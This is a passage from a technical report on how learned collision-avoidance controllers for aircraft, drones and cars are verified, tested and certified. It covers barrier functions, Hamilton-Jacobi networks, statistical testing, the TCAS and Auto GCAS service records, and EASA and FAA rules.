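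Bhave and Khound demonstrated the difficulty with a simulated aircraft that moves in a vertical plane and can push only along its own axis. It can brake with its engine when descending towards an obstacle, but when climbing towards one it can only cut thrust, so gravity limits its deceleration. They trained one barrier without the direction of the obstacle as an input and another with it. In fast approaches from below where braking could still have prevented a collision, the aircraft collided in 16 of 65 runs without the direction input and in 5 with it. In approaches from above, the two barriers did about equally well.

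A barrier can also fail if the model behind it does not match the vehicle. In *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (2026) simulated a small racing car whose tyres can slide. A hand-made barrier derived from a simpler model without sliding was unsafe in 29 to 35% of runs.

### How networks learn the boundary

DeepReach (2021) represents the Hamilton-Jacobi value function with a neural network instead of a grid. It trains without solved examples by sampling random states and times, inserting the network's output into the differential equation, and adjusting the weights to reduce the residual, the mismatch between the equation's two sides. Training begins with short time horizons and gradually extends them.

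The usual DeepReach loss penalizes positive and negative residuals equally, although a value that is too high can mark an unsafe state as safe. Squared error caused the same problem for the stopping-distance network whose output was lowered by 31 cm. ConDR, the method of Givens and colleagues, builds the network so that its output never exceeds the current distance to collision. Its loss pushes the residual to the safe side of zero by at least a margin ε, and an extra term discourages the network from classifying every state as unsafe.

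Givens and colleagues proved that the exact solution of this shifted problem is never above the true value and at most ετ below it, where τ is the time horizon. For the car, with ε = 0.5 m/s and a horizon of four seconds, the solution would understate the distance by at most 2 m. The proof covers the exact solution, which a trained network only approximates. In simulations with 3, 6, 9 and 13 state variables, ConDR marked fewer unsafe states as safe than DeepReach did and had the lowest collision rates, while its filter intervened only slightly more often.

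Directly training a barrier function requires examples of safe and unsafe states. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) first train a network to output positive values on safe samples and negative values on unsafe ones. They then add a penalty for samples where even the best permitted command violates the barrier condition.

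The learned safety boundary depends on the quality of the labels. Vamsi and colleagues criticise earlier work for labelling states by geometry alone, because this teaches the network a smoothed outline of the obstacle. They simulate several emergency manoeuvres from each state, within the vehicle's limits, and label the state safe only if at least one succeeds.

### What a proof must establish

A learned function h is a valid barrier if it meets two conditions. It must be negative at every collision state, so that the region h ≥ 0 excludes all collisions. At every state where h = 0, some permitted command must keep h from falling. Many verifiers check a stronger condition, that some permitted command achieves ḣ ≥ −αh at every state in the region, because the filter enforces this inequality there.

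The car's network f(v) illustrates why the second condition is harder. Let h = d − f(v). Up to 20 m/s, f is never below the true stopping distance, so every state with h ≥ 0 is safe and the first condition holds. But near 20 m/s, f rises by 3.5 m for every extra m/s, so ḣ = −20 − 3.5a. At h = 0, the car would have to brake at 5.7 m/s² to keep h from becoming negative, but its brakes can deliver only 5 m/s². The filter would therefore find no allowed command, even though the car can stop from that state.

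The condition depends on the network's slope, which training on the values alone does not control. A network with slopes of 1, 2, 3 and 4 on the four pieces would be valid, but it would require 50 m at 20 m/s instead of 40 m. Narrowing the pieces from 5 m/s to 1 m/s cuts the excess from 10 m to 2 m, but the verifier then has five times as many pieces to check.

Corners between a barrier's flat pieces need a separate check. *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two state variables, x₁ and x₂, and a control that acts only on x₁. The barrier is 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|, so its safe region is a diamond. On each side of the diamond, a strong enough push on x₁ moves the state back inside. At the top corner, x₂ grows whatever the control does, and a push to either side takes the state out across the edge on that side.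 A check that covers only the flat pieces would approve this barrier, although every trajectory that starts near the top corner leaves the region.

### Verification times and state dimensions

Zhang and colleagues proposed an exact method for ReLU barriers in 2023. It divides the state space into boxes and uses linear bounds to find those where h may be zero. In these boxes it lists every combination of active and inactive units that occurs on the boundary. For each combination, and for each corner where several meet, it then searches for a state in which no permitted command works. These are the largest networks they verified for each system:

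| System | State variables | Hidden units | Combinations on the boundary | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test system | 2 | 512 + 512 | 1,150 | 10 minutes |
| Drone avoiding a tree trunk | 3 | 64 + 64 | 6,545 | 3.3 hours |
| Spacecraft rendezvous | 6 | 32 + 32 + 32 | 207,405 | 3.9 hours |
| Artificial system | 8 | 16 | 37 | 35 seconds |

The eight-variable result is fast because the network is tiny. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the number of state variables matters most, although network size clearly matters too. For the drone, listing the combinations took all but 18 seconds of the 3.3 hours. *SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and Qin, 2024) therefore adds a training penalty that reduces the number of combinations near the boundary. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) presents an algorithm that can either prove a ReLU barrier valid or find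 a counterexample.

Vertovec and colleagues bound the network's value and slope over small regions, combine these bounds with bounds on the vehicle's motion, and split any region where the result is inconclusive. This avoids listing combinations. They verified six barriers for systems with two to four state variables on a graphics card with 6 GB of memory. The fastest proof took 1.7 seconds, and the slowest took 36 minutes and required three million regions. The general-purpose solver dReal took 11 and 30 minutes on the two easiest barriers and timed out on the next two. As in open-loop verification, regions needed the most splitting where the barrier or its condition was close to zero.

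Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables. Their method applies to monotone systems, in which raising a state variable or an input never lowers any later state. It also requires that raising a variable never turns an unsafe state into a safe one. Under these conditions, the method only has to check a limited number of cells along the boundary. It works for the car braking for a wall, because being closer or faster is never safer. It does not work for two aircraft on crossing paths in their natural coordinates, because an aircraft further along its path may already have passed in front of the other. Alavi and colleagues note that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but the collision zone would still have to meet the requirement on unsafe states.

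Proofs for Hamilton-Jacobi networks need a bound on the residual. If the residual is never more than δ on the unsafe side, raising the safety threshold from zero to δ times the horizon makes up for the error. Givens and colleagues point out that a finite sample gives only a probabilistic estimate of δ. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) instead uses formal verification to bound the residual over the whole region. In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026), Clement, Pierro and colleagues search for states that the network wrongly marks as safe and continue training on them. This enlarged the certified region and shortened certification on all their benchmarks.

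None of these methods eliminates the extra computation that additional state variables require for general vehicles. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026), which verifies a related kind of certificate for stability, notes that such verification can become intractable as the number of state variables grows.

### What happens without a proof

Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, tested an unverified learned barrier on a simulated wheeled robot. A network planned the robot's path, and the barrier overrode commands that appeared unsafe. Only 46.4% of 1,000 runs stayed safe. Nath and colleagues attribute the failures to training, which enforces the barrier condition only at sampled states.

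The paper compares this figure with 100% for its own method, which uses no barrier. A network with two hidden layers of eight units steers the robot along a fixed path. Linear bounds over all 100 time steps enclose every trajectory from the starting region under bounded disturbances. This enclosure avoids the obstacles, so the 100% is proved rather than counted from safe runs.

The experiment shows that an unverified barrier can fail more often than not, but it gives little evidence of how common such failures are because it covers only one path and one barrier. Nath and colleagues report no rate for the robot without the barrier, so the barrier may have helped or hurt. They also did not test a verified barrier, so the difference between 46.4% and 100% reflects both verification and a different control method.

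Nath and colleagues show how a small proved component can make a large planner safer, since such planners can have millions of parameters, too many to verify. They sample paths from the planner in advance, prove which ones a small controller can follow safely, and store those. At run time, the robot follows the stored path closest to the one the planner proposes. For a simulated drone in a vertical plane, 78.5% of 126 proposed paths were safe when the drone executed them directly. With the small controller following them, 94.4% were safe, and the proof covered every start in the same region. A proof for a quadcopter with 12 state variables took 36 minutes, but it covers only one path and starting positions within 10 cm of a given point.

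Unverified barriers can also perform well. Bhave and Khound trained a barrier for a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables and checked it only at sampled states. Away from hover, the barrier condition held at no fewer than 99.9% of the sampled boundary states. With the barrier alone, the quadrotor hit an obstacle in 5 of 576 runs from rest. They then added a check that simulates each command before the quadrotor executes it, and brakes if no command passes. There were no collisions with this check, but it has no proof.

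Vamsi and colleagues filtered the commands of a racing planner and reduced unsafe runs from 12 to none on 200 new track layouts. The improvement is too large to be due to chance, but no failures in 200 runs is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to 1.5%.

### Model error, noise and several intruders

Errors in the vehicle model carry over to the filter. On a wet road that allows only 3 m/s² of braking, the filter with α = 1 still lets the car coast at 20 m/s until it is 60 m from the obstacle. Even if the car then brakes as hard as the road allows, it hits the obstacle at 6.3 m/s. The designer can assume a wet road everywhere by using h = d − v²/6, but the filter then keeps a car moving at 20 m/s at least 67 m from the obstacle, even on a dry road.

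A margin like the one in ConDR partly protects against model error. Givens and colleagues proved that if the residual stays at least ε on the safe side, the result still holds when the modelled rate of change of the value is wrong by up to ε. For the car with ε = 0.5 m/s and a four-second horizon, this covers a braking error of about 0.12 m/s², but not the loss of 2 m/s² on a wet road. Vamsi and colleagues report that their filter kept its advantage under large errors in tyre friction, but their evidence comes from simulation rather than proof.

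Sensor errors require a similar correction. If the measured distance may be wrong by up to 1 m and the speed by up to 1 m/s, the car should use h = d − 1 − (v + 1)²/10. At a measured speed of 20 m/s, the boundary moves from 40 to 45.1 m. This correction works only if the errors have a known limit, whereas the ACAS X designers described sensor noise with probabilities.

Barriers that are each valid can also conflict. For example, an obstacle 44 m ahead may require a car to brake at 4 m/s² or more, while avoiding a crash with a car close behind requires it to brake at 3 m/s² or less. No command meets both conditions. Each barrier guarantees that an allowed command exists only when it is applied alone. Proving that one exists for both barriers together requires the state variables of both cars and the obstacle.

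Bhave and Khound assume that such conflicts do not arise. In their 1,152 simulated quadrotor flights among one to four fixed obstacles, the constraints were incompatible at only one time step. With 6 to 10 obstacles and narrow gaps, the quadrotor collided once in 288 flights when the added check covered one step ahead, and never when the check also simulated a longer stretch of braking. The experiments did not include moving intruders, which would be harder to avoid. Vamsi and colleagues let the filter violate the learned barrier when necessary, but never the vehicle's physical limits. Their filter therefore always returns a command, but the command may be unsafe.

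More caution protects against all these problems, but it also rejects states from which the vehicle could avoid a collision. In one test, Bhave and Khound started the quadrotor close to an obstacle and moving towards it. Braking could prevent a collision from 103 of the 288 starting states, but the learned barrier classified only 48 states as safe, none of which led to a collision. A hand-made barrier with cautious settings classified only 27 as safe, also without a collision. Less cautious settings accepted more states, but across the two simulated aircraft 19 to 36% of those led to collisions. The hand-made barrier was better for a simple vehicle that can accelerate directly in any direction.

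Worst-case caution is a particular problem in air traffic because it assumes a hostile intruder. If the intruder can climb as fast as the ownship, it can match any climb and prevent a gap from opening. A worst-case filter limited to climbs and descents then could not guarantee separation for two aircraft at the same altitude on a collision course, however early it alerted. A usable filter therefore has to assume some limit on the intruder's behaviour, and its guarantee holds only while the intruder stays within that limit.

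### Proving the filter or proving the policy

A proof about the filter does not depend on a particular controller's choices, so it remains valid when engineers retrain the policy. By contrast, Julian and Kochenderfer had to verify the HorizontalCAS networks again after retraining them. Zhang and colleagues describe a valid barrier for the drone that failed verification when they tied it to a particular controller, because that controller chose a bad command at one boundary state where another permitted command was safe.

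The filter can also be much smaller than the policy. When Nath and colleagues computed reachable sets for a planner with three hidden layers of 256 units, the sets grew without limit, even though the actual trajectories did not. Their 16-unit controller was small enough to verify.

A filter guarantees that the vehicle stays in the safe set but not that its manoeuvres are sensible, and a poor policy may make the filter intervene constantly. The filter also has to run on board, so engineers must certify its software, sensors and timing. High-dimensional systems remain difficult because the barrier has to be valid at every boundary state of the vehicle and its surroundings. The barriers proved by Zhang and colleagues and by Vertovec and colleagues do not cover two aircraft that both manoeuvre.

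For vertical advisories, the regions that Jeannin and colleagues derived could already serve as a filter. The filter would pass on the network's highest-scoring advisory among those that are still safeable, an approach often called shielding. It would have replaced every unsafeable advisory found in the check of the nine vertical networks, without retraining the networks. Safety would still depend on the assumptions behind the regions, including how the intruder flies and how quickly the pilot responds.

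## Evidence from random testing and from systems in service

Random testing bases intruder behaviour on recorded flights instead of assuming limits on it. It works for any policy, including a network too large to verify, because the tester only has to run the policy.

### From radar tracks to test encounters

The encounters come from an encounter model, a statistical model of how aircraft move when they are close together. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe how researchers built the models that preceded ACAS X from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. The researchers searched the tracks for encounters and fitted probability distributions that preserve the links between variables, such as the tendency of aircraft to fly faster at higher altitudes.

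Such a model often consists of two Bayesian networks, which are graphs showing how variables influence one another. One gives the probability of each starting situation, and the other gives the probability of each variable's next value given the current values. To create a test encounter, the computer draws a starting situation and then extends both flight paths step by step. If the aircraft are in contact with air traffic control, it generates their paths jointly, because a controller's intervention affects both. Otherwise it generates each path separately.

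When there are too few recorded flights of a new type of aircraft, engineers have to rely on expert judgement. *Method to Characterize Potential UAS Encounters Using Open Source Data* (2019) also points out that encounters designed to trigger collision avoidance may not suit tests of a system meant to keep aircraft well clear of each other.

### Estimating the risk ratio

To estimate the risk ratio, the tester runs the same encounters with and without the system. If 10,000 encounters lead to 400 near mid-air collisions without it and 50 with it, the risk ratio is 50/400, or 0.125. Katz, Moss and colleagues cite an estimate that TCAS reduces risk by the same factor of eight when one aircraft has it, and by a factor of 62 when both aircraft have it and both pilots respond.

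Some studies save computing time by using only encounters that end in a near mid-air collision if no aircraft manoeuvres. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022) did this to test networks that detect intruders. The risk ratio is then the share of these encounters that still end in a near mid-air collision. But such a set cannot reveal collisions that the system causes, like the one in which the ACAS Xu networks turned an aircraft into the path of an intruder that would have passed 4,300 ft away.

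The choice of encounters also affects the results in other ways. Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, reproduce FAA figures that compare TCAS with a version of ACAS Xa on three sets of simulated encounters:

| Encounter set | Encounters | Near mid-air collisions per million, TCAS | Near mid-air collisions per million, ACAS Xa | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM | 5,956,128 | 218 | 174 | 20% |
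| SAVAL | 75,173,906 | 436 | 363 | 17% |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 41,060 | 18,730 | 54% |

ACAS Xa did better on all three sets, but the rate for TCAS differs by a factor of almost 190 between them. The number of collisions per flight hour is such a rate multiplied by the number of encounters per hour and by the probability that a near mid-air collision is an actual collision, which Katz, Moss and colleagues put below 0.1.

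### How many runs a rare failure needs

If a policy fails a run with probability p, the chance that N independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)^N. After N successes, a tester can rule out, at 95% confidence, every p for which this chance is below 5%. Solving (1 − p)^N = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/N, because ln 20 ≈ 3.

| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate consistent with the test |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 |
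| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion |

A simulator that completes a thousand encounters per second would need 35 days to run three billion, and the test would have to start again after every change to the policy. Measuring the failure rate takes even longer than bounding it. An estimate accurate to about 10% needs roughly 100 failures. At a failure rate of one in a billion, that means 100 billion runs, or three years on the same simulator.

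On the other hand, the required number of runs does not depend on the number of state variables or the size of the network. Testing a 12-variable quadrotor takes as many runs as testing the braking car, whereas a grid-based proof for the quadrotor would be infeasible.

### Making failures more common

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by simulating dangerous encounters more often than they occur and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose the intruder suddenly turns towards the ownship in one encounter in 100,000, and the policy fails in 1% of those cases. The failure rate is then one in ten million, so observing about 100 failures would take a billion ordinary runs. If the tester makes the intruder turn in half of all runs, 20,000 runs produce about 100 failures. Each failure is weighted by 2/100,000, the true probability of a turn divided by its probability in the test.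 The estimate is 100 × (2/100,000) / 20,000, which is again one in ten million.

The method can miss failures that the tester did not anticipate. Suppose the policy also fails in one in a million encounters where the intruder flies straight. The 10,000 straight runs in this test would almost certainly include no such failure, and the estimate would be eleven times too low. Methods such as cross entropy adjust the sampling automatically over several rounds, but they too have to find a type of failure before they can sample it more often.

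Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failures instead of estimating the failure rate. Lee and colleagues train a reinforcement learning agent to choose the disturbances in a simulation, such as a pilot's unplanned turns and climbs. The agent gets a reward for a near mid-air collision, or a penalty equal to the distance of closest approach if there is none. At every step, it also receives the logarithm of that disturbance's probability. These logarithms add up to the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability, so among all failures, the most probable one earns the highest total reward.

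A search for failures in a prototype of ACAS Xa ran 2,000 rounds from each of 100 starting situations and found a near mid-air collision in 18 of them. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, ordinary random simulation found none. In one of the failures, two aircraft crossed in altitude after one had received an advisory but before its pilot reacted. The pilot then began to climb from below the intruder, straight towards it. A search with three aircraft found failures in 25 of 100 situations. In some of these, all three aircraft received conflicting coordination messages and held the same vertical rate. The TCAS and ACAS X teams already knew of this flaw and were working on it.

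The 18% is the share of starting situations from which the search found a sequence of events that ends in failure. It is not a failure rate, and many of those sequences were extremely unlikely. A search that finds nothing also does not prove that no failure exists. The method is most useful for debugging and for comparing systems. Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 starting situations for failures of ACAS X that TCAS would have avoided and found 28, from 10 situations. The reverse search, for failures of TCAS that ACAS X would have avoided, found 39, from 22 situations.

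### Statistical guarantees for learned controllers

Statistical model checking uses the probability of rare events to decide whether to accept a policy. The tester chooses a tolerated failure rate ε and a tolerated chance δ of accepting a policy that fails more often than ε. If both are 1%, 459 runs without a failure are enough, because 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is just below 0.01.

Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, built random testing into training. Their method trains a network on a set of scenarios, then tests it on new random ones. It adds any failures to the training set and resumes training. Once the network passes, the method enlarges the region of starting states and repeats the process.

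They applied it with ε = δ = 1% to a cart balancing a pole and to a quadrotor with 12 state variables. The final regions were, respectively, 6.14 and 224 times as large as those for which a conventional controller had a mathematical certificate. If these are ratios of volume, both regions are about 57% wider in each direction, and the quadrotor's ratio is larger because volume grows much faster with width in 12 dimensions than in four. In the enlarged quadrotor region, four networks trained by standard reinforcement learning methods broke a limit in 15 to 54% of runs. But those networks had not trained on their own test failures, and each took about 10 processor-core hours, compared with about 14,000 for the successful quadrotor network.

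The guarantee has several limits. "Safe" here means staying within bounds on position, speed and tilt for a fixed time, with no obstacles or other traffic. Training repeats until a network passes, and each attempt has up to a 1% chance of accepting a network that is not good enough. These chances add up over many attempts unless the final network gets one more independent test. The guarantee also applies only to the simulator. Both networks from the first training stage had passed the test on their smaller region, but they crashed or failed to complete a flight through waypoints in a more detailed simulator. The final networks completed similar flights on a real quadrotor, including in wind from a large fan.

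Scenario optimisation gives a similar guarantee for the outcome of a design calculation. Suppose an engineer simulates 459 stops with random brake strengths and delays, and sets the car's extra braking margin to the largest that any of these stops needed. With 99% confidence, at most 1% of future stops drawn from the same distribution will need a larger margin. The number of runs required grows with the number of adjustable quantities, and is about 1,900 for ten, provided that the optimisation problem is convex, meaning roughly that it has no separate local optima. Network training is not convex and adjusts thousands of weights, so engineers test the finished network on fresh runs instead.

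Conformal prediction puts error bars on the predictions of any model. If a model predicts where each of 99 recorded intruders will be in ten seconds, the next intruder from the same population has at least a 95% probability of being within the 95th smallest error of its predicted position. A safety filter needs a limit on the intruder's behaviour and could use that distance. But the 95% is an average over all intruders, so if one in twenty turns sharply, the limit could be wrong for all of those and still meet the guarantee.

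Many tests of learned policies are too small to support strong claims. In *ROVER*, Sakano, An and colleagues (2025) checked 100 drives by a network in a racing game for violations of formally written rules, and used the violations to guide retraining. Even 100 drives without a violation would only bound the violation rate at 3%, and they say their method does not address rare events.

### Safe on average and safe in every state

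A controller that is "safe with probability 99% over this distribution" can fail in any set of states that the distribution produces at most 1% of the time. For example, a car controller might brake half a metre before the safety boundary, or immediately if the car starts closer than that. If the brakes engage a hundredth of a second late, a car moving at 20 m/s travels 20 cm before it begins to brake, so it crashes if it starts within 20 cm of the boundary.

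If starting states are drawn uniformly from the safe set, with speeds up to 20 m/s and distances up to 100 m, 0.12% of them lead to a crash. The controller therefore meets the 1% standard, and it has a 59% chance of completing 459 runs without a crash. An attempt to prove the controller safe would fail, because it crashes from some states in which a collision is still avoidable.

The failure rate also depends heavily on the distribution of starting states. If every run starts within a metre of the boundary, 10% of them end in a crash, with the same controller and brakes. Encounter models rarely produce such states because most recorded flights stay well apart. Only about a tenth of the random encounters that Genin and colleagues simulated included a decision on which safety depended, and Bak and Tran's backward search found slow-intruder collisions that their 150 million random runs missed.

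Simulation does have one advantage over proof, because it can include sensor noise and pilot delays without becoming much harder to run.

### Flight tests

Flight tests check whether the simulation matches reality. NASA flew ACAS Xu at Edwards Air Force Base in November and December 2014 (Marston and Baca, 2015, *ACAS-Xu Initial Self-Separation Flight Tests*). Design World reports that the campaign used a civilian version of the Predator B drone in encounters between two remotely piloted aircraft and various crewed ones. NASA (2018) lists a second ACAS Xu campaign in the summer of 2017. In June 2018 the same type of drone flew with detect-and-avoid equipment and no chase aircraft to watch for traffic.

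Such campaigns include few encounters. The ACAS Xa team flew 279 scripted encounters in its two main developmental tests. Even if these had been random draws and all had succeeded, they would bound the failure rate at only about 1%. They were not random, because the crews had to keep a safe separation at all times. Katz, Moss and colleagues write that such flights are not meant to show that a system meets its safety requirements. The flights are useful for correcting the simulation and exposing problems it left out. For instance, a later nine-month trial of ACAS Xa across the United States led to changes in the traffic advisories and the tracking software.

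### The record of TCAS

TCAS has been in wide use since the mid-1990s. Jet airliners now have about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours, a rate nearly a hundred times lower than in 1970. Radar, transponders and procedures also improved over that period, so this fall can't be used to measure the effect of TCAS. The eightfold and 62-fold reductions come from simulation, because nobody can observe the same traffic without TCAS.

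We would need about two billion hours of service without a collision to show, from service alone and at 95% confidence, that a new system's collision rate is no higher than one in 650 million hours. The world's jets together fly about 75 million hours a year, so that would take about 26 years.

Near misses provide information much faster than collisions do. Whenever TCAS issues a resolution advisory, it broadcasts the details, and researchers combine these with radar data on the surrounding traffic. The combined data showed where the structure of the airspace was causing unnecessary alerts, which the ACAS X designers then reduced. The data also cover actual pilots and sensors, unlike a simulation. But a system can work as intended and still not prevent a collision, as happened with TCAS when an airliner and an Army helicopter collided over Washington in January 2025.

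### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of a fighter jet that is about to hit the ground. Shapiro explains in *Point of Recovery* that the system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital terrain map. If the pilot does not react to a warning, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at 5 g. It therefore works much like a safety filter, with a human pilot in place of the learned policy.

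In tests that ended in 2010, Auto GCAS made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure. If those recoveries were random draws, they would bound the failure rate at about one in 560. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. A pilot who has lost consciousness at low altitude has almost no other way to survive, so each confirmed save is strong evidence that the system works in that situation.

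A count of saves still lacks a denominator, such as the number of dangerous dives or unnecessary recoveries. The same problem once delayed the programme. Pete Mapes, the Air Force physician who reviewed it in 2003, told Shapiro that the earlier accident study was unusable because it had no denominators. After he added flying hours, the data showed that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from slow reactions or incapacitated pilots, rather than combat or mechanical failure.

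The ground is also easier to avoid than an aircraft. It does not turn, so the safety boundary is nearly as sharp as the braking car's, and the system can wait until the last moment to act. The Auto GCAS record therefore provides little evidence about encounters with an intruder that manoeuvres. It also provides none about deep networks, because the system uses path prediction and a terrain map, according to published descriptions. TCAS and ACAS X likewise rely on other methods, hand-written rules for TCAS and a score table for ACAS X.

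### What a service record could show for a learned policy

GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a US government audit, reports that the FAA had approved more than 1,000 waivers for drone flights beyond the operator's sight by December 2025. Most of these drones detect other aircraft through the positions that those aircraft broadcast. The operator usually has to steer the drone away, but some drones have software that manoeuvres automatically. The audit does not specify whether any of that software is learned.

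The arithmetic for TCAS would also apply to a learned policy on a drone, ship or car. General aviation in the United States has about one mid-air collision per four million flight hours, so a drone fleet would need 12 million hours without a collision to show that it does at least as well. If engineers retrain the network in the meantime, hours flown with the old version are only indirect evidence about the new one. A clean record may also reflect empty airspace or an attentive operator. By logging every close encounter, with the policy's commands and the operator's interventions, engineers could distinguish these explanations much sooner than by counting collisions.

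## What regulators accept as evidence

A system builds a service record only after an authority approves it, so the first approval has to rest on other evidence. Simulation studies and flight tests show whether the avoidance logic is good enough. The software standard DO-178C covers whether the onboard program carries out that logic correctly. RTCA and EUROCAE wrote the standard together, and both the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept it.

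DO-178C sorts software into five levels by the harm a fault could do, and it requires more evidence as the potential harm increases. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, B for hazardous failures, C for major ones and D for minor ones. Level E covers software that has no effect on safety.

### Why DO-178C does not fit learned parameters

Under DO-178C, engineers write down what the software must do, break these requirements into smaller ones, and link each line of code to the requirement it serves. They test every requirement and measure how much of the code the tests execute. If no test reaches some part of the code, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the program contains something nobody asked for.

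The rule "brake when the distance falls to v²/8" fits this process well. A reviewer can link its single comparison to the requirement, and one test on each side of the threshold covers both outcomes.

If a neural network computes a car's braking point f(v) from its speed v, the car runs code that multiplies inputs by weights, adds the results and replaces negative numbers with zero. Engineers can link these lines of code to a requirement to evaluate the network. But no requirement explains why the slope of f changes at 10 m/s, even though the weights and these changes in slope determine when the car brakes.

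Measuring test coverage doesn't help either. The version of f that is 31 cm too low runs the same code as the original and differs in one stored number. A single test executes every line that computes the output, so both versions reach full coverage, although one makes the car crash. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer make the same point about networks in general in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. They add that engineers train a network on powerful computers and then run it on much smaller ones in the aircraft, which can subtly change its outputs.

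Engineers can treat a score table as the specification, even though its numbers, like a network's weights, were not written by hand. They can judge the table in simulation and use DO-178C to show that the program looks up the right entry. A network trained directly on simulated encounters has no such specification.

### EASA's proposed rules

EASA classifies AI systems by the role they leave to people (EASA, 2026). Level 0 systems only gather and analyse information. Level 1 systems support a person's decisions, Level 2 systems act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention. A network that advises a pilot would presumably be Level 1, and a drone that avoids traffic with nobody watching would be Level 3.

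EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It describes them as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. They cover Levels 1 and 2. The comment period closed in March 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA still had to respond to the comments. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

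According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, EASA's first proposal covers supervised learning (from examples with known answers) and unsupervised learning, and leaves reinforcement learning for later. It therefore covers the training method of only some of the networks in the simulation experiments. Julian and colleagues used supervised learning to train theirs to copy a finished table, while Wulfe's network and the Lincoln Laboratory network learned from simulated encounters, which is reinforcement learning.

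EASA's concept paper gives applicants guidance while the rules are being prepared. Proposed Issue 03 (EASA, 2026), released in June and open for comment until 12 August, extends the 2024 version to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which works with explicit rules and logic) and Level 3. EASA still has to consolidate the proposal.

EASA's guidance centers on "learning assurance". Because nobody can check each parameter against a requirement, applicants document and check the process that produced the parameters. They define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, and test the finished network on independent data. They also show that converting the network for the flight computer has not degraded it. To meet one objective, LM-04, they must give a quantified bound on how much worse the network may do on new inputs than on its training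 data. Christensen and colleagues point out that EASA acknowledges that the bounds from learning theory are usually too loose for large networks.

The biggest obstacle to certifying learned collision avoidance is its level of criticality. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept learned components only below levels A and B, and only if engineers trained them offline by supervised learning. Christensen and colleagues warn that a wrong ACAS X advisory could have catastrophic consequences. A network that selects advisories would therefore probably fall under level A or B, even if it only copies a table.

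### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA has started with individual applications instead of general rules. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues' summary of its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the agency keeps existing certification processes wherever they work. It intends to begin with low-risk functions and with networks that stay fixed once in service. When existing methods fall short, the FAA and the applicant agree on the required evidence in a document called an issue paper.

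Collins Aerospace used this process for a small network that replaces a slower algorithm for recommending a cruising altitude. The pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation, so the function is at level D. Collins described the network and its operating conditions, the training data and procedure, and the test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper setting out how such evidence could satisfy its requirements.

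Cofer works for Collins, so this is the applicant's account. The case shows that the FAA can approve a method for certifying a learned function, but it is a weak precedent for collision avoidance because a wrong resolution advisory can turn an aircraft into another one's path, whereas a poor altitude suggestion usually wastes some fuel.

The FAA has also told industry which properties of a trained network it wants applicants to measure. These include how closely the outputs match the expected ones, the expected error in use, the confidence in that estimate, the sensitivity to small input changes, and whether the data cover all valid inputs. The large ACAS Xu network of Julian and colleagues, for example, matched the table's advisory in 98% of states, but that figure does not show whether the mismatches in the other 2% are harmless or could lead to a collision.

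### The joint standard

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been working since 2019 on a counterpart to DO-178C for machine learning. Its European name is ED-324. Earlier papers call the American version AS6983, but the current drafts are titled ARP6983, and SAE uses the prefix ARP for recommended practices.

According to SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for an FAA meeting, the first issue of the standard covers only supervised learning with networks that stay fixed in service, at level C or below. A first ballot, which ended in April 2025, produced about 1,800 comments. The committee then planned to publish in June 2026, but its page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists ED-324 as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. A report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

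According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA objects that the draft focuses too much on how engineers develop a network and too little on evaluating the finished product. The objection has merit for collision avoidance, since only simulation revealed that the first small ACAS Xu networks were less safe than the lookup table. But tests and proofs of the finished product can miss faults, and a disciplined development process can prevent some of them.

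### A certification argument worked through

Engineers can avoid much of this difficulty when a network only has to copy a table. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues proposed a way to do so for ACAS Xu in 2021, and Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, developed it further in 2026. They call the result a Safety Net. The argument runs as follows:

1. The score table is the specification. At every grid point, the required output is the advisory with the best score.
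2. Engineers train a network on every grid point. They need no separate test data, because the network only has to memorise the table.
3. They run the trained network on every grid point and store each disagreement, with the correct advisory, in a small correcting table.
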